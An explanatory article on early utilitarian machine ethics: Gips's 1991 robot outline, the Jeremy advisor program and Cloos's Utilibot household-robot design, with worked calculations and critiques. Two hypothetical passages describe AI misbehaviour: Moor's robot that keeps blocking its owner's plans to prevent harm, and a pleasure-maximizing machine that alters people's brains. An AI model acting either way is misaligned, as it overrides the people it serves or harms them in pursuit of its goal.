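# Early machine ethics programs based on utilitarianism

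## Gips's outline of a robot that weighs consequences

Between 1991 and the mid-2000s, a few researchers asked whether a machine could work out the right thing to do by adding up the good and bad each option would cause. James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, outlined such a robot in 1991. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen later wrote Jeremy, a working prototype that gave ethical advice, and Christopher Cloos sketched a design for a household robot, Utilibot. All of them drew on utilitarianism, a moral theory that includes a method for this calculation.

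Their work belongs to machine ethics, which is research on making machines decide and act in ethically acceptable ways. Computer ethics, an older subject, deals with how people build and use machines. Because the machine makes the choices in machine ethics, someone has to specify what makes one choice better than another, in enough detail for a computer to follow.

### The theories the designers had to choose from

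Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge an action only by its consequences. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave it its classic form in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), and the fourth chapter is close to a set of instructions. For each person an act affects, one lists the pleasures and pains it seems likely to bring, values each by its intensity, duration, certainty and so on, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. One then adds up the results for everyone. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every moral judgment, only to keep the procedure in mind. Later machine ethicists mostly worked with hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure (total pleasure minus total displeasure for everyone affected), counting each person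 equally.

Deontological theories, by contrast, hold that some actions are right or wrong in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that for the most familiar deontologists, certain choices are forbidden however good their results. Such rules can conflict, and in 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross addressed this with the idea of a prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists five basic ones: keeping promises, repairing past wrongs, returning favors, promoting the general good and not harming others. Promoting the general good is more or less the whole of utilitarianism, but Ross treats it as one duty to weigh against the others.

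The philosopher James Moor gave the field its names for different kinds of ethical agents. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the first kind merely has ethical effects, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The second kind, such as a cash machine, has safeguards built in by its designers but no principle it could apply to a new case. The third, an explicit ethical agent, represents ethical principles and reasons from them. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have features like consciousness and free will. Moor recommends the explicit agent as the target for research because it is interesting enough to be worth building and modest enough to be possible. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, the roboticist Alan Winfield calls the step from the second kind to the third a very big one that researchers are only beginning to take.

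### Why not Asimov's laws?

Gips sought an explicit ethical agent well before Moor named the concept. He presented *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991) at a workshop on human and machine cognition in Perdido Key, Florida, then expanded it for the book *Android Epistemology* (MIT Press, 1995). Anderson and Anderson (2011) call the article "seminal" in their *Introduction* to a part of the anthology *Machine Ethics*, which reprints it. The paper is short and has no accompanying program. Gips describes it as speculative and credits two other speakers at the workshop, Jack Adams-Webber and Kenneth Ford, with the first actual computer system for ethics he had heard of.

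Gips's 1991 outline starts with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 science fiction story. The laws forbid a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Subject to that, the robot must obey human orders, and subject to both, it must protect itself. Gips sets aside how the laws would be implemented and objects to their content: "These are laws for slaves." He wants robots that behave "more like equals, more like ethical people". He does not argue the point further, but under the laws, a robot whose owner idly tells it to walk into a furnace must obey, so long as no human gets hurt.

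Moor raises a different objection, which is more troubling for people who accept robots as servants. Taken seriously, Asimov's First Law might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, and a robot assistant might keep blocking its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. Moor objects to the principles Asimov's robots follow, but still classes the robots as explicit ethical agents because they consult principles before they act.

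### Four components

If robots are to behave like ethical people, the next thing to settle is how ethical people behave, and here Gips turns to moral theory. A robot that reasoned along consequentialist lines would need four things:

1. a means of representing how things stand now
2. a procedure for coming up with actions it could take
3. a forecast of how things would stand after each of those actions
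4. a measure of how good or desirable each forecast outcome is

A robot on night duty in a care home, for example, might hear a resident call out. It first has to describe the situation, including who is in the room, who is asleep nearby, and whether the cry sounds like pain or a bad dream. Next it generates options, such as going in, waking the nurse or waiting, and predicts the result of each. Going in might startle the resident, and waking the nurse would deprive her of some sleep but bring help if something is wrong. Finally it scores each predicted situation and carries out the action that leads to the highest score.

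Gips admits that prediction is extremely difficult to program, but he places the ethics in the fourth component, apparently because the other three are morally neutral. A burglar's robot would need them too, and might use the same software to describe the house and predict when the owner will wake. An ethical robot would differ from the burglar's in which outcomes it ranks as better.

This is mostly right, but slightly oversimplified. The robot can never choose an action that the second component doesn't generate, however good that action would have been. If a description omits the sleeping neighbor, her discomfort won't count in the score. Somebody has to decide what is worth describing, and that is partly an ethical decision.

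The outline also leaves out chance. Gips writes of predicting "the situation" that would result from each action, but a real robot would face several possible results with different odds. When Anderson and Anderson summarized the paper twenty years later, they added the word "likely", writing that the best action is the one likely to have the best consequences.

### The weighted sum

For the fourth component Gips gives a general formula. The score of a situation is

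Σ wᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the amount of pleasure, happiness or goodness that falls to person i, wᵢ is the weight that the evaluator assigns to that person, and the Σ means that one multiplies the two for each person and adds up the results. Classic utilitarianism is the case where p is pleasure (with pain counting as negative) and every w is the same. Changing the weights gives other moralities, and Gips goes through several. An ethical egoist has a weight of 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, which "eases the calculations" but makes for unpleasant company. An ethical altruist has 0 for himself and a positive weight for everyone else. One can also give more weight to people who are badly off, or to people one knows well.

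An invented case shows how much this matters. One person must choose between two actions that affect both them and someone who is worse off. Action X would give the decider 10 units of pleasure and the other person 2. Action Y would give the decider 5 and the other person 6.

| Weighting | Decider's weight | Other person's weight | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 12 | 11 | X |
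| Double for the worse off | 1 | 2 | 14 | 17 | Y |
| Egoist | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | X |
| Altruist | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Y |

The facts are the same in every row. If the decider's weight stays at 1 and the other person's is w, then X scores 10 + 2w and Y scores 5 + 6w, so Y scores higher when w exceeds 1.25. A programmer cannot determine from the formula whether w should be above or below 1.25.

Gips gives extra weight to the worse off in reply to the common objection that utilitarianism may permit harming a few unfortunate people to increase total well-being. Philosophers call this weighting prioritarianism. It only partly answers the objection, because under any fixed weighting a large enough gain to the well-off still outweighs a loss to the worse off. It also requires the robot to find out how well off everyone is before it acts.

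Giving extra weight to friends and family addresses a different problem. Gips asks whether you would sacrifice a close relative to save two strangers in a distant country. If everyone has equal weight and equal stakes, saving the strangers gives the higher total. The relative would have to count for more than two strangers to change that result, and most people probably do weight their relatives that heavily.

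For a theorist, this is a bigger departure than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most of which can be accepted or rejected separately. One, which prioritarians reject, is that equal benefits matter equally, whoever gets them. Another is that the ranking of outcomes does not depend on who ranks them. Weights for friends and family violate both. Two robots working for different families could have the same facts and predictions about an accident and still differ on whom to help first.

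### What the sum leaves open

Gips leaves what p measures in the formula to one's theory of value. Bentham would choose pleasure, while others would choose happiness or well-being. The choice would change what a robot does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone wants to drink from a glass that they believe contains beer but that really contains acid. A robot that scored outcomes by how far people get what they currently want would hand over the glass, but one that scored them by pleasure and pain would not. Using pleasure also has problems, because a robot that maximized it would have a reason to connect people for life to a machine that fed them pleasant illusions, which many people would refuse.

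Someone must also decide whom to include in the sum. Gips reviews who has counted as a person through history, discussing women, foreigners and people of other races and religions, then turns to people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots. Leaving someone out has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero, so choosing whom to include is the largest weighting decision. If the robot is not itself a person whose pleasures count, an altruist robot that treats everyone else equally is identical to a strictly utilitarian one.

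These gaps remained as the field grew. In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) discuss many "free variables" of consequentialism, where people's intuitions conflict about the best setting.

Gips seems most worried about measurement, which he calls a "tremendous problem". The robot would have to predict pleasure or well-being in a form that is "additive, or even comparable". If Jones would enjoy having the window open and Smith would enjoy having it shut, the robot needs a measure of how much each of them cares, on a common scale, to compute a total. Philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. Asking people what they would choose reveals the order of each person's preferences, but not whether Smith's are stronger than Jones's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many proposed solutions, all of which have been criticized.

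In the earlier example, a small error is enough to make the robot choose wrongly. Suppose it weights everyone equally, as a utilitarian should, but records the worse-off person's pleasures as too low because she is stoical. If her real pleasures are more than 1.25 times what the robot records, it picks X when Y is the right action. Misreading a person's scale has the same effect on the sum as giving that person the wrong weight. So "everyone counts equally" has no definite meaning for a machine until someone has solved the comparison problem, and Gips offers no solution.

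### Rules, saints and advisors

This is why Gips does not recommend consequentialism, even though the paper's only formula is for it. He writes that consequentialist theories look the most "scientific" at first glance, but that deontological theories "seem to offer more hope". He has in mind something like the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which include "Don't kill", "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". A program can check an action against such a list without adding up anyone's pleasure.

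A robot following Gert's rules would still need the third component, because his list also includes "Don't cause pain", and the robot cannot follow that rule without predicting what its actions will do. The rules can also conflict, as when keeping a promise would hurt someone. Gert would allow a person to break a rule when an impartial rational person could advocate publicly allowing the violation. Gips finds this reasonable but "tough to implement", which is a fair assessment, since the robot would need a program to work out what such a person could advocate.

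Gips also considers a third tradition, Aristotle's, in which people become good by practice. He notes that it fits well with neural networks, which learn from training instead of explicit rules. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, credit Gips and a 2000 paper by Allen and others with introducing the field's two broad approaches, which are programming a theory in from the top down and letting a machine learn good behavior from the bottom up.

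Utilitarianism's constant demands are a much bigger problem for people than they need be for a machine. Under the theory, anyone about to eat in a restaurant or buy a movie ticket ought to ask whether the money would do more good feeding starving children. Critics say that people cannot live this way. Few humans manage to be moral saints, Gips replies, "But a robot could." He suggests that a government or a rich philanthropist might build thousands of them and send them out to help people. The philosopher Christopher Grau responded to this idea at the 2005 machine ethics symposium of AAAI, the American society for artificial intelligence. Gips himself wonders whether we would like the consequences. His robots closely resemble the harm-preventing ones that Moor thought Asimov's First Law would set loose.

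Gips suggests, in a single sentence, that an ethical reasoner might instead serve best as an advisor, telling people which action would be best and why. An advisor would be much easier to build, because a person can describe the situation, list the options and estimate how each would turn out for everyone involved, leaving the machine with only the fourth component, the evaluation. Jeremy, the first of these projects to carry out such an evaluation in a running program, was an advisor of this kind.

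## Jeremy, a program that adds up pleasure

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, wrote Jeremy with Chris Armen, who was at Amherst College by 2006. The Andersons are married, according to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010). They named the program after Jeremy Bentham.

Jeremy seems to date from 2004. The Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, lists it under that year with the note "AAAI Workshop". AAAI's contents page for a 2004 workshop on agent organizations includes a paper by the three called "Towards Machine Ethics". The better-known paper, from the 2005 machine ethics symposium, came later and also covers W.D., a companion program that weighs several duties.

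The project's original purpose was partly to give evidence that ethics is "representable and computable", Michael Anderson recalled in the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Hedonistic act utilitarianism was the obvious place to start. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) calls it "ideally suited to the task" because Bentham described it as "moral arithmetic". *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) gives the fullest account of their reasoning. They wanted a theory that tells an agent which action to take, and required it to be consistent, to cover every dilemma, to be possible to follow, and to agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought hedonistic act utilitarianism met the first three requirements, but most ethicists think it fails the fourth, mainly because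 it can permit violations of individual rights.

Anderson and colleagues also give practical reasons for building advisors before machines that act. An advisor has a user to supply the facts, can serve a few people in a limited range of situations, and can leave the decision to the person when even the experts disagree. The researchers also expected the public to accept a machine that advises more easily than one that acts on its own moral judgments. Their 2006 article reports no trial of Jeremy with users, so it offers no evidence about public acceptance. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2024) later found that people also distrust utilitarian advisors, which is discouraging for programs like Jeremy.

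### A run of the program

A user of Jeremy describes an action and names a person it affects. The user then picks one label for how pleasant the result would be for that person, on a five-step scale from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and another for how likely that result is. The user repeats this for each person affected and each action under consideration.

The program turns the pleasure labels into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the likelihood labels into 0.8 for "very likely", 0.5 for "somewhat likely" and 0.2 for "not very likely". It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total.

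Suppose Ann and Ben share an apartment, and Ann wants to know how to celebrate her birthday. She would love a loud party, but Ben might not. A quiet dinner would please her less, and there is a small chance that Ben would enjoy it too.

| Action | Person | Pleasure | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Ann | Very pleasurable (2) | Very likely (0.8) | 1.6 |
| Party | Ben | Somewhat displeasurable (−1) | Somewhat likely (0.5) | −0.5 |
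| Dinner | Ann | Somewhat pleasurable (1) | Very likely (0.8) | 0.8 |
| Dinner | Ben | Somewhat pleasurable (1) | Not very likely (0.2) | 0.2 |

The party scores 1.1 and the dinner 1.0, so Jeremy recommends the party. If the totals had been equal, the program would have displayed both actions, because the theory counts them as equally right. The labels are so coarse that some ties will be accidental. Dinner at Ann's favorite restaurant and dinner at her second favorite might both be "somewhat pleasurable", and Jeremy would treat them as equally pleasant.

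In 2007 the Andersons published a slightly different formula:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Here intensity might run from 2 to −2, as in Jeremy, and duration might be a number of days. The 2006 description of Jeremy doesn't include duration. This may not be a contradiction, since the 2006 article says Jeremy has "simplified input requirements" and the 2007 formula is for the theory in general. But including duration can change the result. If the noise affects Ben for two days and every other effect lasts one, his −0.5 becomes −1.0. The party's total then falls to 0.6, which is lower than the dinner's.

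### From labels to numbers

Duration isn't the only thing that can change the result. Small changes to the numbers behind the labels have the same effect:

| Change | Party | Dinner | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.0 | Party |
| "Very pleasurable" scores 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Dinner |
| "Somewhat likely" means 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Dinner |
| Ben's displeasure lasts two days, the rest one | 0.6 | 1.0 | Dinner |

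The party wins only if "very pleasurable" scores more than 1.875 or if, with that score kept at 2, "somewhat likely" means less than 0.6. Anderson and colleagues give no reason for choosing 2 and 0.5, and it is hard to see what reason they could have given. The pleasure labels rank "very pleasurable" above "somewhat pleasurable" and both above zero. Scoring "very pleasurable" at 1.5 would keep that order just as well as scoring it at 2, but adding up the scores requires knowing how far apart the labels are.

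A standard way to check Jeremy's scores for one person, such as Ann, is to offer her a choice between an evening that she is sure to find somewhat pleasurable and a gamble between a very pleasurable evening and a neutral one. If she would take the gamble once the chance of the very pleasurable evening reached one half, "very" is worth twice as much to her as "somewhat", and Jeremy's scores are right. If she would take it only once the chance reached two thirds, "very" is worth only 1.5 times as much, and she should have the dinner. Her answers also depend on how she feels about risk, so this method would make a cautious person seem to get less out of intense pleasures than she does.

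Both scales also have fixed limits. The worst score one person can contribute is −1.6, for a result that is very displeasurable and very likely. Three people who are each very likely to find something somewhat pleasurable contribute 2.4. So a prank that mildly amused three people would get a positive total even if it left a fourth in agony. The theory doesn't require this, since it puts no upper limit on how much a pain can count. Jeremy also counts "not very likely" as 0.2 whether the real chance is one in five or one in a million, and in the second case it overstates the risk by a factor of 200,000.

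Jeremy also accepts only one pair of labels per person for each action, although many actions could turn out well or badly for the same person. Suppose Ann is planning a surprise party for Ben, with a 0.8 chance that he finds it somewhat pleasurable and a 0.2 chance that he finds it very displeasurable. The usual score is the party's expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, or 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If Ann enters only the likelier outcome, she gets 0.8, and if she enters only the bad one, she gets −0.4. She could get the correct total by entering Ben twice, as though he were two people. She could also describe the party as "very pleasurable" and "not very likely", which is false but happens to score 0.4. Both workarounds require her to understand how expected utility is calculated.

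Bentham's list included a related factor, the "purity" of a pleasure, meaning the chance that it won't lead to pain afterwards. Jeremy has no place to enter that either.

### Ann's pleasure and Ben's

Gambles can show how Ann's pleasures compare with each other, but not how they compare with Ben's, and Jeremy scores a "very pleasurable" result as 2 for everyone. If Ben feels everything k times as strongly as Ann, the party scores 1.6 − 0.5k and the dinner scores 0.8 + 0.2k. The dinner is then the right choice if k is greater than 8/7, which means that Ben's feelings are at least about 14 percent stronger than Ann's.

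This problem worried Gips, and the proposed solutions mostly replace one assumption with another. One could stretch each person's scale so that their best outcome scores 1 and their worst scores 0, but then someone who barely cares what happens would influence the total as much as someone whose health depends on it. The Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth suggested counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, and treating each as equal for everyone. That would give more weight to people who draw finer distinctions between their feelings. Utilitarians acknowledge the problem. Torbjörn Tännsjö, who defends the theory in *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (1998), counts measurement and interpersonal comparison among its crucial problems.

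In practice Jeremy avoids the problem because one user chooses all the labels. If Ann thinks Ben's annoyance would be about as strong as her own mild pleasure, she can pick labels to match. People make comparisons like this all the time, as when a parent decides which of two crying children needs attention first, and these comparisons are often good enough. But the program cannot check whether Ann's comparison is right.

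A machine that had to detect pleasure for itself would need to know what to measure. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) reports an emerging view in neuroscience that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A programmer might then define pleasure as activity in those regions. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that an extremely powerful machine with the goal of maximizing this activity might alter people's brains so that they got the greatest possible pleasure from lying still on the ground. Jeremy could not do this, because it only ranks the options that somebody types in. But the example shows how much Jeremy relied on Ann to define pleasure when she picked a label.

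Bentham's theory is easier to apply to simulated people, because whoever writes the simulation decides what they gain and lose. *Blueprints for Machine Ethics* (2024) presents a program that applies it this way, and compares the theory with altruism and egoism across artificial societies.

### Would a machine do better than a person?

Anderson and colleagues say that an ideal version of a system like Jeremy might follow hedonistic act utilitarianism better than people do. People tend to estimate instead of doing the arithmetic, favor themselves and those close to them, and usually think of only a few possible actions. An ideal system would calculate exactly and impartially, and it could consider all the possible actions. Jeremy itself falls short of this ideal because its user has to supply every action, person and estimate.

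Exact arithmetic helps only a little when the inputs are this rough. If "somewhat likely" covers any chance from 0.35 to 0.65, with "very likely" above that range and "not very likely" below it, then the party's true total could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.65 and the dinner's anywhere from 0.65 to 1.35, even if Jeremy's pleasure scores are perfect. These ranges overlap, so Jeremy's totals of 1.1 for the party and 1.0 for the dinner don't show which true total is higher.

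The program is impartial in that it counts every name equally, which would stop a user from openly giving her own pleasure double weight. But Ann has easier ways to get her party. She can describe Ben's reaction as less likely than it is, or leave him out, in which case the party wins by 1.6 to 0.8. She may not notice that she is doing it. The program might then make things worse, because a biased guess looks more objective with a total next to it. The 2021 interviewers asked the Andersons whether machines would stay impartial if they came to think as humans do. Susan Anderson replied that designers should not be trying to reproduce human thinking, or even human values, because "We are not ideal beings!" But human failings still enter an advisor like Jeremy through the data its users supply.

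The third advantage depends on the user too. If Ann never thinks of holding the party at a friend's house, Jeremy can't recommend it. In 2007 the Andersons made a more modest version of the claim, imagining an advisor that would prompt its user to think of alternatives and consider the effects on everyone involved. A checklist like this could do more good than the arithmetic, since someone who has to enter a line for Ben at least has to think about him.

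They also suggested in 2007 that a machine's speed would help with decisions that affect a great many people, such as those a president or chief executive might make. That would be true if the data already existed. But to compare three policies that affect 10,000 people, a user would have to choose 60,000 labels on Jeremy's input screen before the program could do the addition, which would take almost no time.

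The Andersons answer most of these objections by saying that a human utilitarian needs the same data. Nobody can apply the theory without estimating how much pleasure each action would bring to each person, and how likely that pleasure is. They regard getting this information as a problem for AI in general, separable from the problem of using it to work out the right action. They conclude that a machine with the same data as a person can follow the theory at least as well.

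This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the difficulty of measuring pleasure is a problem only for machines. If nobody can compare Ann's pleasure with Ben's, human utilitarians have the same problem. But the conclusion applies only to the last and easiest step. Lander University's course notes, *The Hedonistic Calculus*, identify putting numbers on pleasure as the major problem with Bentham's method, and Jeremy does not solve it. The program does establish that the theory is precise enough to run once someone has supplied the numbers, which was a good part of its purpose.

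### Which consequentialism?

A programmer who could measure everyone's pleasure perfectly on a common scale would still have to decide what to do with the measurements. Shulman and colleagues raised this problem in 2009. LessWrong's *Moral divergence*, an online summary of their paper, lists several choices that consequentialists still dispute. Those who care about pleasure disagree over how much value to give each kind of experience. Others care about whether people get what they want, and they disagree over whether someone has to know that their desire has been fulfilled. If Ben moves abroad and wants Ann to keep his plants alive, she could water them, or let them die and send him old photographs. If only his feeling of satisfaction counts, sending the photographs would be just as good as watering the plants.

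A program's recommendation can also depend on whether it adds people's scores or averages them. If the only two people in a world each had a score of 1.0 and had a child, leaving all three with 0.8, the total would rise from 2.0 to 2.4 but the average would fall from 1.0 to 0.8. A program that maximized the total would therefore recommend having the child, and one that maximized the average would advise against it, even if both used the same scores.

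Writing Jeremy required settling some questions like these. *Types of Utilitarianism* distinguishes maximizing versions of the theory from satisficing and scalar ones. Jeremy is a maximizer, so it recommends the party over the dinner even though the party scores only a tenth of a point higher. A satisficing program would accept any action that was good enough, which might include both. A scalar program would report that the party was slightly better, without labeling either action right.

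Shulman and colleagues think these choices matter, even though human consequentialists of different schools tend to recommend much the same things. They point to psychological research suggesting that people reach most moral decisions by unconscious intuition and find the arguments afterwards. If so, human utilitarians may agree with each other mainly because they share intuitions, rather than because of their theories. A machine with only the theory would lack any intuition its designers had not written down, and might follow the theory to conclusions that its human supporters would never act on. Shulman and colleagues therefore recommend that machine ethics draw on moral psychology as well as philosophy. Jeremy avoided the worst of this problem because its user had the missing intuitions and could ignore a total that seemed wrong.

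## Utilibot and the problem of predicting consequences

Jeremy's user had to supply every estimate that went into the program's total. Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, sketched a household robot that would make the estimates itself, using sensors, medical statistics and a record of what it had observed. He planned three versions but described only version 1.0 in detail, and he reported no working robot.

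Cloos was mainly worried about accidents. He cited 12 million nonfatal injuries in the home each year, and a robot that mops floors and uses the stove could add to them. The designers of an earlier care robot, Care-O-bot, had duplicated its critical sensors and restricted its movements during certain actions. Cloos considered this "hard coding" of safety a short-term fix. He wanted a robot that could judge how any action would affect someone's health.

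### Four modules

Cloos calls the robot's decision-making software Wellnet and divides it into four modules:

1. The User Network estimates how healthy the user is and how that is likely to change.
2. The Environment Network estimates the dangers in the house.
3. The Decision Network adds the actions the robot could take and a utility, or numerical value, for each outcome.
4. The Wellnet Planner finds the course of action with the highest expected utility.

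The User and Environment Networks are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached to the links. The user would fill in a medical questionnaire and wear a NASA monitor that transmits heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. Experts and published statistics would provide the starting probabilities, and the robot would revise them as readings came in. The Environment Network would store probabilities, such as how likely a fall is when the floor is wet, and mark the dangerous spots on a map of the house.

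Suppose the robot starts with a 0.1 percent chance that its user is having a stroke, and she then reports a numb arm. If 80 percent of people having a stroke report numbness and 2 percent of other people do, the chance rises to about 4 percent. Cloos cites evidence that chronic high blood pressure makes a stroke four times as likely. For a user with that condition, the starting chance would be 0.4 percent, and the numb arm would raise it to about 14 percent. Jeremy, with its coarse labels, would probably have counted both chances the same. The robot's figures are more precise, but their accuracy depends on the 80 percent and 2 percent estimates that somebody gave it.

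### Planning more than one step ahead

Choosing the best single action isn't enough for housework. If the robot sprays cleaning fluid on fruit that someone left on the countertop, nobody suffers until a person eats the fruit. The Wellnet Planner therefore treats the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of choices made in steps, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The model needs three things besides a list of states and actions:

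- S₀, the state in which the robot starts
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′
- R(s), the immediate reward for being in state s, which can be negative

The long-term value of a state, U(s), then follows from a standard equation:

U(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) U(s′)

The sum is the probability-weighted average value of the states that might follow an action. "Maxₐ" means taking the highest such average among the available actions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts compared with the present. Because U appears on both sides, each state gets part of its value from the states after it. A poisoning lowers the value of the state in which someone eats the fruit, which lowers the value of the state in which the fruit is wet with cleaning fluid. The robot therefore has a reason to move the fruit first.

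Cloos would solve the equation by policy iteration. The computer starts with an arbitrary policy, meaning a choice of action for every state, and calculates the value of each state under that policy. It then replaces any action for which it finds a better one, and repeats both steps until no action changes.

### Vital signs in place of pleasure

Version 1.0 would measure health rather than pleasure, with utilities from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. Cloos suggests that if a body temperature of 108°F or more is fatal, it should score −1000, and a high fever of 104°F might score −800. He argues that this scale is not arbitrary, because healthy values such as a blood pressure of 120/80 are much the same for all humans.

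Biology may determine the two ends of the scale, but it doesn't determine the scores between them. A straight line from a normal 98.6°F at +1000 to 108°F at −1000 would give 104°F a score of about −150. Cloos instead assigns it −800 without giving a reason. A 90 percent chance of death combined with a 10 percent chance of ideal health also has an expected utility of −800. If these scores measured final outcomes, the robot would therefore prefer a treatment that killed 89 percent of patients and cured the rest to leaving someone with a fever of 104°F. The planner might avoid this if its model included the fact that most fevers pass, which would compensate for the flaw in the scale.

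Version 1.0 would also monitor only one person, so it would never have to compare one person's well-being with another's. A visitor who slipped on the wet floor would not affect its score. Version 2.0 would add pleasure and pain, using a questionnaire about how healthy the user feels. Version 3.0 would add a second person and use game theory, but Cloos doesn't explain how it would measure both people's well-being on one scale. The version he describes most fully is utilitarian mainly in that it maximizes a total, although that total covers only one person.

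### When to mop the floor

Cloos gives the robot three chores: making tea, cleaning the countertop and mopping the floor. He wants it to learn the user's habits and mop when she is least likely to walk through. Suppose that a fall subtracts 600 points, that she falls 5 percent of the times she crosses a wet floor, and that future outcomes are not discounted (γ = 1).

| Plan | Chance that she crosses | Chance of a fall | Score |
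|---|---|---|---|
| Mop now | 0.3 | 0.015 | −9 |
| Mop later | 0.02 | 0.001 | −0.6 |
| Never mop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot correctly ranks mopping later above mopping now, but it ranks never mopping highest, because a clean floor barely improves anyone's vital signs. A designer can fix this by adding a reward for a clean floor, which Cloos's planner allows. With a reward of 5, mopping now scores −4, mopping later scores 4.4 and never mopping still scores 0.

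That reward also determines how many clean floors offset an injury. At 5 points per clean floor, 120 clean floors offset one fall. If the user were at home all day and the robot had to either mop now or not mop at all, it would mop if the reward were above 9 points. Cloos says that designers would settle conflicts such as speed against safety by specifying the rewards. So designers would have to decide how much risk to accept for a clean floor, although the robot could learn the probability of a fall from experience.

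Cloos also lets the robot ask the user whether she will be in the kitchen in the next twenty minutes. If her answers were always right, the robot could mop at once when she said no and wait when she said yes, which would raise the expected score from 4.4 to about 4.8. The robot then depends on its user for information, as Jeremy did, but only when its own estimate isn't good enough.

### Aspirin for a suspected stroke

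A wrong model can do more damage in an emergency. If Utilibot detected an emergency, it would call an ambulance, give the user a chewable aspirin, supply oxygen through a mask and transmit her vital signs. Cloos calls these "non-threatening actions" and cites a 1997 medical text for the claim that aspirin greatly reduces the risk of death from a stroke.

Current advice for the public is different. Cleveland Clinic tells people not to take aspirin for a suspected stroke. More than 85 percent of strokes come from blood clots, and aspirin helps prevent further clots, but the rest come from bleeding in the brain, which aspirin can make worse. Harvard Health's *Should I take an aspirin if I think I'm having a heart attack?* advises people not to take it on their own for a suspected heart attack either. First aid guidance from the American Heart Association still allows aspirin for chest pain in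 most alert adults, but its summary for stroke recommends only a stroke recognition scale.

Utilibot would have no good way to tell whether a stroke was caused by a clot or a bleed. Doctors use brain scans, which *Clinical features and novel technologies for prehospital detection of intracerebral haemorrhage* calls the gold standard. The *Systematic Review of Prehospital Prediction Models for Identifying Intracerebral Haemorrhage* reports that existing screening tools have limited accuracy in identifying bleeds before patients reach a hospital. Cloos's example of a stroke calculation uses a single category, "stroke", so the robot would not represent its uncertainty about which kind had occurred.

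Aspirin might still have the higher expected utility if the only alternative were no aspirin. *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* summarizes two large trials in which early aspirin led to about 10 fewer deaths or recurrent strokes per 1,000 patients with suspected clots. If 850 of every 1,000 strokes are clots, giving aspirin to all 1,000 patients would prevent roughly 8.5 deaths or recurrent strokes among those with clots. Aspirin would have to cause about 57 extra deaths or recurrent strokes per 1,000 patients with bleeds to cancel that benefit. *Managing acute stroke in low-resource settings* reports that 773 patients in the same trials had bleeds, and that those given aspirin did no worse than those given a placebo, though the trials weren't designed to test this. It raises the possibility of giving aspirin to every stroke patient where no scanner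 is available.

But a robot that can call an ambulance would do better to wait for the scan before giving aspirin. The trials started aspirin within 48 hours, so a short delay probably gives up little of the benefit, and it spares people with bleeds the risk. The *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) also recommends mobile stroke units, ambulances equipped to diagnose and treat strokes, where they exist. Utilibot's planner could calculate that waiting is better if its model separated clots from bleeds and included aspirin after a scan as an option. Without those features, it could harm the user even if its calculations were correct.

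### Too many consequences to compute?

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had raised a more general objection in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). As Cloos paraphrases it, nobody can calculate all the consequences of every action for everyone affected, for all time. A robot that had to do this before acting would never act.

Cloos replies that the objection confuses a criterion of rightness, which says what makes an action right, with a decision procedure, which an agent uses to choose an action. The best move in chess is the one that leads to the best result against perfect play, but people who accept this still choose their moves by looking a few turns ahead. Similarly, utilitarianism can be true even if nobody can calculate all the relevant consequences. Cloos says most utilitarians use it as a criterion, so the robot can use decision theory as its procedure.

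The reply successfully defends the theory but helps the robot less, because Utilibot's procedure is a smaller version of the same calculation. Cloos admits that the possible outcomes multiply exponentially and that accounting for every combination would be impossible, so he proposes grouping outcomes by their attributes. The stroke example shows that whether this grouping is good enough depends on which consequences it leaves out. The reply also weakens his case against hard coding. If utilitarianism only supplies the standard, the procedure that best meets it might be a list of fixed rules, including one against giving aspirin before a scan.

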